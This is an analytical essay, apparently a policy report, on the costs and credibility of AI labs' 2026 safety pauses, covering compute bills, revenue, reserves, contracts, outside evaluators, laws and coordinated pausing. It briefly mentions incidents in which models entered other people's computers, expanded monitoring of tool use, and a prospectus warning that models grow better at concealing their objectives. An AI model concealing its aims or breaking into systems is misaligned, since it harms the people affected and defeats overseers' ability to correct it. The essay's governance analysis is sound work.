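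The real waste was probably smaller, because much of the capacity had other uses. OpenAI continued its smaller training runs and evaluations during the August pause, and it moved safety research to its new, more secure systems before other work. In September, it used some of its capacity to run agents that simulated attacks on its defences, which OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls "high-compute red-teaming".

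Anthropic seems to have been short of machines in the third quarter, even though it paused part of its training then. It spent $5.0 billion that quarter on expensive short-notice compute, which it would have had little reason to buy if many of its chips had been idle. But that figure covers the whole quarter, so Anthropic could have had spare machines for a few weeks in August.

Anthropic might have ended its pauses sooner with more reviewers, but spare chips probably would not have helped much. Reviewers had to judge each environment that its automatic checks had flagged, and they sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms.

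The new safeguards also use computing after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the inference, or running of models, that it monitors. OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, and whenever Astra uses tools. If OpenAI has already paid for the chips, its compute bill stays the same, but less capacity is left for research and customers. Unlike a two-week pause, monitoring slows research for as long as the rules last.

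### Revenue, investors and suppliers

Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, which included its August pauses. Its operating loss that quarter came mainly from short-notice compute and a donation charge, neither of which was related to a pause.

Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slowdown since the second quarter mainly to rivals' better models, including Astra, rather than to pausing. If he is right, OpenAI took customers from Anthropic in September after pausing its own frontier training in August, so it evidently didn't lose much ground by pausing. Mowshowitz also reports that prediction-market estimates of Anthropic's value fell by only about 4% when its third-quarter revenue became known.

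The delay to Anthropic's new base model would probably not affect revenue until 2027. Third-quarter revenue is therefore good evidence about the cost of a short pause in testing, but almost no evidence about the cost of the pre-training delay.

Investors knew about the delay when they bought Anthropic's shares, and they still wanted more than the company had planned to sell. Anthropic increased the sale from about 825 million shares to about 980 million and priced them at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had set on 10 November, The Tech Portal reports. The sale initially raised $81.3 billion, beating SpaceX's June record of $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50.

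Anthropic's offer price valued it at $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion that investors had discussed in early October. The delay became public in between, but so did the slower third-quarter growth and the full size of the compute bill, so it would be hard to separate their effects.

Suppliers also continued to do business with both labs. Chip and computing companies, including Broadcom, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares after it disclosed the delay. Anthropic's total compute obligations rose from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion between 2 and 10 November. Oracle's notice of a delay at one of OpenAI's sites was about electricity, not a pause.

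Suppliers' share prices would be a poor measure of these pauses. Under take-or-pay contracts, a supplier receives the same money during an 11-day halt as before it, so its shareholders have little reason to react. They would care much more about a pause long enough to make the lab order less or to put the lab's payments at risk.

### How strong a test were these pauses?

OpenAI twice stopped frontier training within about two months, even though it plans to spend an average of $56 billion a year more than it takes in and a delay could worry the investors it depends on. Anthropic postponed an important training run even though the delay could have hurt its share sale. These decisions are strong evidence against the simplest fear, that a lab with a huge bill will never stop anything.

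But the pauses cost the labs little. Suppose a lab expects a new model to bring in $10 billion a year. A two-week delay would cost it about $380 million in revenue, and a six-month delay would cost it $5 billion. The longer delay would also give customers time to move to competitors, and some wouldn't come back. On the earlier estimates, a large compute bill starts to affect a lab's decision when a pause could exhaust its cash or frighten off its investors. None of these pauses came close to either, so we can't tell from them whether a lab would keep its pledge or give up after three months.

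Five of the eleven pauses also directly followed incidents, including all the broad halts to reinforcement learning. After an incident, a lab has good reasons to stop even if it never made a pledge. Its models have entered other people's computers, the victims may sue, and the incident could happen again if the lab keeps using the same systems. Pause pledges are meant for a harder case, in which tests suggest a danger but nothing has gone wrong yet and the model is ready to sell. The closest examples are Astra in August and GPT-6.1 Astra in September. OpenAI released Astra within four weeks, and it already had a month-old model on sale when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

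OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses also overlapped in August, partly because OpenAI's disclosure about its models had prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. Each lab therefore lost less ground to the other than it would have by pausing alone, but labs can't count on future pauses overlapping.

The table may also make the labs look more careful than they were, because it can include only the pauses they chose to disclose. A lab may have seen warning signs and carried on without outsiders knowing, just as outsiders didn't know about Anthropic's April freeze until August.

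Anthropic's release pause could become a much better test. It is open-ended, Anthropic had no clear duty to begin it, and it delays products that customers would probably buy. If rivals release better models during the pause, Anthropic will have to choose between its safety work and the revenue growth it needs to make much larger compute payments starting in late 2027.

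## What would make a pause pledge more credible?

Anthropic can currently afford to pause for several months, but no rule requires it to remain able to do so as its bills rise. The most direct remedy is to set aside money for a pause.

### A reserve for a stated length of pause

A lab could name the longest pause it is prepared for and hold enough cash to pay its suppliers and staff for that long. Under the earlier assumptions, six months without sales would cost Anthropic $47 billion if the pause began now and about $70 billion if it began in late 2027. The reserve would have to grow with every large contract, so the board would see before signing how much harder a pause would become. Anthropic's 2023 promise on finances, since abandoned, had the same aim but didn't specify a length or an amount.

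No leading lab is known to have such a reserve. Anthropic holds far more than $70 billion, but it can spend all of it on computers. A firmer commitment would put the money in escrow, where an outside holder releases it only for agreed purposes, such as paying suppliers during a pause.

The main objection to holding a reserve is its cost. If investors want a 10% return and safe short-term investments pay 4%, a $70 billion reserve costs $4.2 billion a year. A competitor without one could spend the money on computing. A reserve also protects a lab only from ruin, so the lab would still lose revenue by pausing.

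### Contracts with a way out

A lab could also commit to less fixed capacity and rent more under contracts it can cancel. Suppose a year's computing costs $10 billion under a fixed contract, or $13 billion under one that the lab can end with 90 days' notice. In a year without a pause, the lab pays an extra $3 billion for the right to cancel. If it pauses on the first day of the year and gives notice immediately, it pays about $3.2 billion, which is $6.8 billion less than under the fixed contract. The flexible contract therefore lowers the lab's expected cost only if the chance of such a year-long pause is above about 31%. A lab that fears bankruptcy might buy it at lower odds, as people do with fire insurance.

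Anthropic already has some cancellable capacity from SpaceX, though it seems to have cared more about getting the computing quickly than about being able to cancel. Suppliers can't offer such terms on all their capacity, because lenders rely on long contracts when they finance new data centres.

A third option is a clause that suspends payment during a safety pause. No lab is known to have one. If a contract is worth $12 billion a year and the clause stops payment for up to six months, a six-month pause would cost the supplier $6 billion, or $3 billion if it can rent the machines to somebody else at half the price. To break even on average, the supplier would have to charge an extra annual fee equal to that loss multiplied by the yearly chance of a pause.

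| Chance of a pause in any year | Fee if the supplier finds another customer at half price | Fee if the machines stand idle |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $150 million (1.25% of the contract) | $300 million (2.5%) |
| 10% | $300 million (2.5%) | $600 million (5%) |
| 25% | $750 million (6.25%) | $1.5 billion (12.5%) |

A real supplier would charge more because its own lenders expect payment every month. It might charge less if the lab agreed to add the missed months to the end of the contract, although the machines would be older by then.

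The chance of a pause depends partly on the lab's honesty. A supplier who feared that a lab would call a sales slump a safety pause would use the bottom row to price the clause. The fee would therefore fall if someone other than the lab decided whether the danger was real.

Suppliers might at least discuss such terms. Rajat Rana, a lawyer at Quinn Emanuel, told Reuters in September that data-centre contracts had changed massively since January. But lenders were already uneasy about the growing use of force majeure clauses, and they would probably like a safety clause even less.

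### Evaluators inside the lab

In September, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers with lasting, employee-like access. They check whether a lab keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

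A basic weakness of pause pledges is that outsiders can't see whether a lab has kept them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its delayed training run, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security work is finished. An evaluator with access to the training schedule could confirm the original date and whether the security work is finished.

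By mid-October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports these terms:

- Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models are off limits.
- Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.
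- Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report, needs approval to publish.

The arrangement has already given outsiders a useful independent figure to compare with Anthropic's own judgment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the change to help from AI. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is also based on a doubling of the pace of progress, though METR measured something narrower.

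Critics doubt that there are enough evaluators, or that they are independent enough. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", whereas large banks have teams of resident examiners. The labs also choose their evaluators, and Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Thezvi concludes that the labs are not giving the full employee-like access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

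A bigger limitation is that METR can report a problem but can't stop a model. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have a regulator behind them that can issue orders. Evaluators could trigger a pause only if a lab promised in advance to pause when they found that a model had crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced such a promise. The same finding could also activate the payment clause, which would reassure suppliers.

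### Criteria that management can't easily reinterpret

A pause pledge would be more credible if the lab published the tests, the passing scores and the safeguards before training began, so that an outside evaluator had something definite to check. OpenAI's test for release, that risk be "sufficiently minimised", leaves too much to management's judgement.

Anthropic's 2023 promise to define each level's tests in advance was a step toward a more credible pledge. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company later dropped the promise without explicitly mentioning the removal in its main version history, though a marked-up document linked from the same page showed it. A notice period would help. If a weaker rule took effect only six months after publication, a lab couldn't relax a standard in the weeks before a release that had to meet it.

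The usual objection is that tests go out of date, and Anthropic's experience with ambiguous results suggests this is a real problem. A fixed waiting period avoids it because nobody needs to judge how dangerous the model is. Anthropic has begun a small experiment of this kind, in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that safety work is exempt and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. Still, an evaluator could check a 14-day rule far more easily than a judgment that risk is acceptable.

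### What the laws can enforce

Laws could fix the weakness that evaluators leave in place, because a company can't rewrite a statute when it becomes inconvenient. But most existing laws only require a lab to follow rules it wrote for itself.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and explain any material change within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, takes the same approach. The legislature's original text would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version left this out. Illinois has taken up the subject in SB 315. If more states adopted rules like California's, there would be more enforcers, but a state that can only fine a lab for breaking its framework can't order it to pause.

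| Law | Does it hold a lab to its own framework? | Can the authorities order a halt? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Union, AI Act | Partly, through a code of practice that labs may sign | Yes, for sales in the EU | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is more |

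SB 53's $1 million fine is trivial beside a bill of $70.7 billion a year. The law's compliance duty may not cover Anthropic's pause clauses, because the company files a separate document to comply, an arrangement Thezvi describes as one submission for the law and another "for real". But SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a lab that claimed to be pausing while continuing development could still break the law.

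The EU's powers are much stronger. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a powerful general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it. A fine of 3% of revenue would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. The Commission can also make commitments that a provider offers during talks binding, which is the closest any of these laws comes to making a voluntary pause pledge enforceable. But the power covers sales in Europe, so it wouldn't prevent a lab from training a model in Texas or selling it in America.

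The United States has no federal law like this. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that the government could already, with almost no preparation, require American companies to slow down. A reader replied beneath the group's article that no law allows it. Amodei has asked for such a law, and in June he called for mandatory testing of models for risks such as cyberattack and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November proposal would let regulators block internal training as well as commercial releases, Mathur reports. He would also leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law.

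### Why an order might change the bill

Contract law treats a government order to stop differently from a company's own decision to stop. American courts may excuse a company from performing a contract if a government order that it did not cause prevents it from doing so, and many force majeure clauses list government action. A compute supplier also has less reason to suspect that a lab is pausing to escape an expensive contract, because the lab can't issue the order itself.

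Labs shouldn't count on this, however. An order to stop training doesn't prevent a lab from paying its cloud supplier, and many contracts exclude payments from force majeure for that reason. The lab could argue instead that the order had destroyed the purpose of the contract, but courts rarely accept this, and a lab that could still use the machines to serve customers would probably lose. Its case would be even weaker if the order followed its own negligence.

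A legislature could specify who pays when a regulator orders a halt, but none of the laws above does so. Without such a rule, labs and suppliers would do better to specify this in their contracts. The supplier could charge less for a clause that applied only to government orders than for one that a lab could trigger itself.

### The prospectus as a promise

By selling shares, Anthropic took on a duty to tell investors the truth. Its prospectus warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue (Tech Trenches). It also says that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic expects that its ability to measure how well its models' aims match people's intentions may decline, because the models have become better at concealing their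 objectives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

If Mowshowitz is right, the document contains no promise to pause unilaterally. He also thinks it downplays both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

Securities law makes it risky to lie in a prospectus, and the law that protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits doesn't cover a company's first public share sale. But a company can warn that safety could slow it down without promising that it will. If Anthropic sincerely meant to pause when it filed the prospectus and changed its mind a year later, the original statement would still have been true. Anthropic would have to avoid misleading investors about the change, which would at least make it hard to drop the pledge quietly.

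Investors are also unlikely to enforce a pause, because they generally have to show that a misleading statement cost them money. Abandoning a pause would bring new products to market sooner and might well raise the share price. Investors would have a stronger claim after a disaster, if the share price collapsed and the company turned out to have exaggerated its safeguards. So the law gives companies more reason to be accurate about safety than to keep any particular pledge.

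The prospectus probably helps a board that wants to pause, since shareholders can't easily say they weren't warned. WPXI reports that the shares closed 15.9% higher on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay to January, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise isn't good evidence that investors like pauses.

A lab could strengthen its pledge by putting it in its certificate of incorporation, which management can't change on its own. OpenAI's certificate already contains its rule on safety decisions. A detailed technical pledge would soon need amending, so the certificate might state only the duty to pause and leave the tests for when it applies to a separate document.

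### Pausing together

Many of the labs' reasons for weakening their pledges concern competitors. In their 2023 paper *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers address this by pausing together. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would then study the danger, put precautions in place, and resume only when they met agreed safety thresholds.

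Alaga and Schuett described four ways to organise pauses: voluntary pauses backed by public pressure, a formal agreement among developers, a shared auditor, and a legal requirement. They saw antitrust law as an obstacle, since competitors who agree to withhold products can look like a cartel. Amodei raises the same problem with his own plan, in which companies in democratic countries would jointly limit the rate of progress with government support. He says that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and in November he described stopping AI development as "infeasible and undesirable".

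The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, asks governments to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. These tools would make a later agreement possible, but the letter doesn't commit any lab to a pause.

The White House accord of 29 September doesn't either, although the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it. They agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text, which says "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law as the technology develops. Mascellino (2026) reports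 in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements for now. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord could still help by spreading outside checks to labs such as Meta and xAI, whose pledges are among the vaguest.

A pledge to pause only if everybody else does is easy to make, because one refusal cancels it. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all supported Amodei's September proposal, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and Beijing called it a "Cold War playbook". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving the matter to the industry and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he asked everyone to slow down.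 A joint slowdown tends to preserve the labs' current ranking, which gives those at the back a reason to refuse.

If the labs did agree, they would solve much of the competition problem and some of the debt problem. Customers couldn't leave for a newer model, so a pausing lab's revenue would probably stay close to flat for longer. By the earlier estimates, Anthropic could then pay its bills for about four years, compared with less than three if its revenue halved. Investors would also have no faster-moving rival to switch to.

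But the labs sized their compute commitments for growth, and a joint pause would stop growth for all of them. Anthropic's payments would still rise steeply in late 2027. A lab would earn less from reselling capacity than if it paused alone, and suppliers would face several large customers asking for relief at once.

Short joint delays avoid most of this. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Even if Anthropic's revenue didn't grow during the wait, the company would use up only about $4 billion to $6 billion of cash.

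A joint pause of a year or more would need an agreement about compute payments as well as models. If labs had to keep paying, those with the least cash would press for an early end. If the government suspended the payments, data-centre companies and their lenders would bear the loss and have the same reason to want the pause to end.
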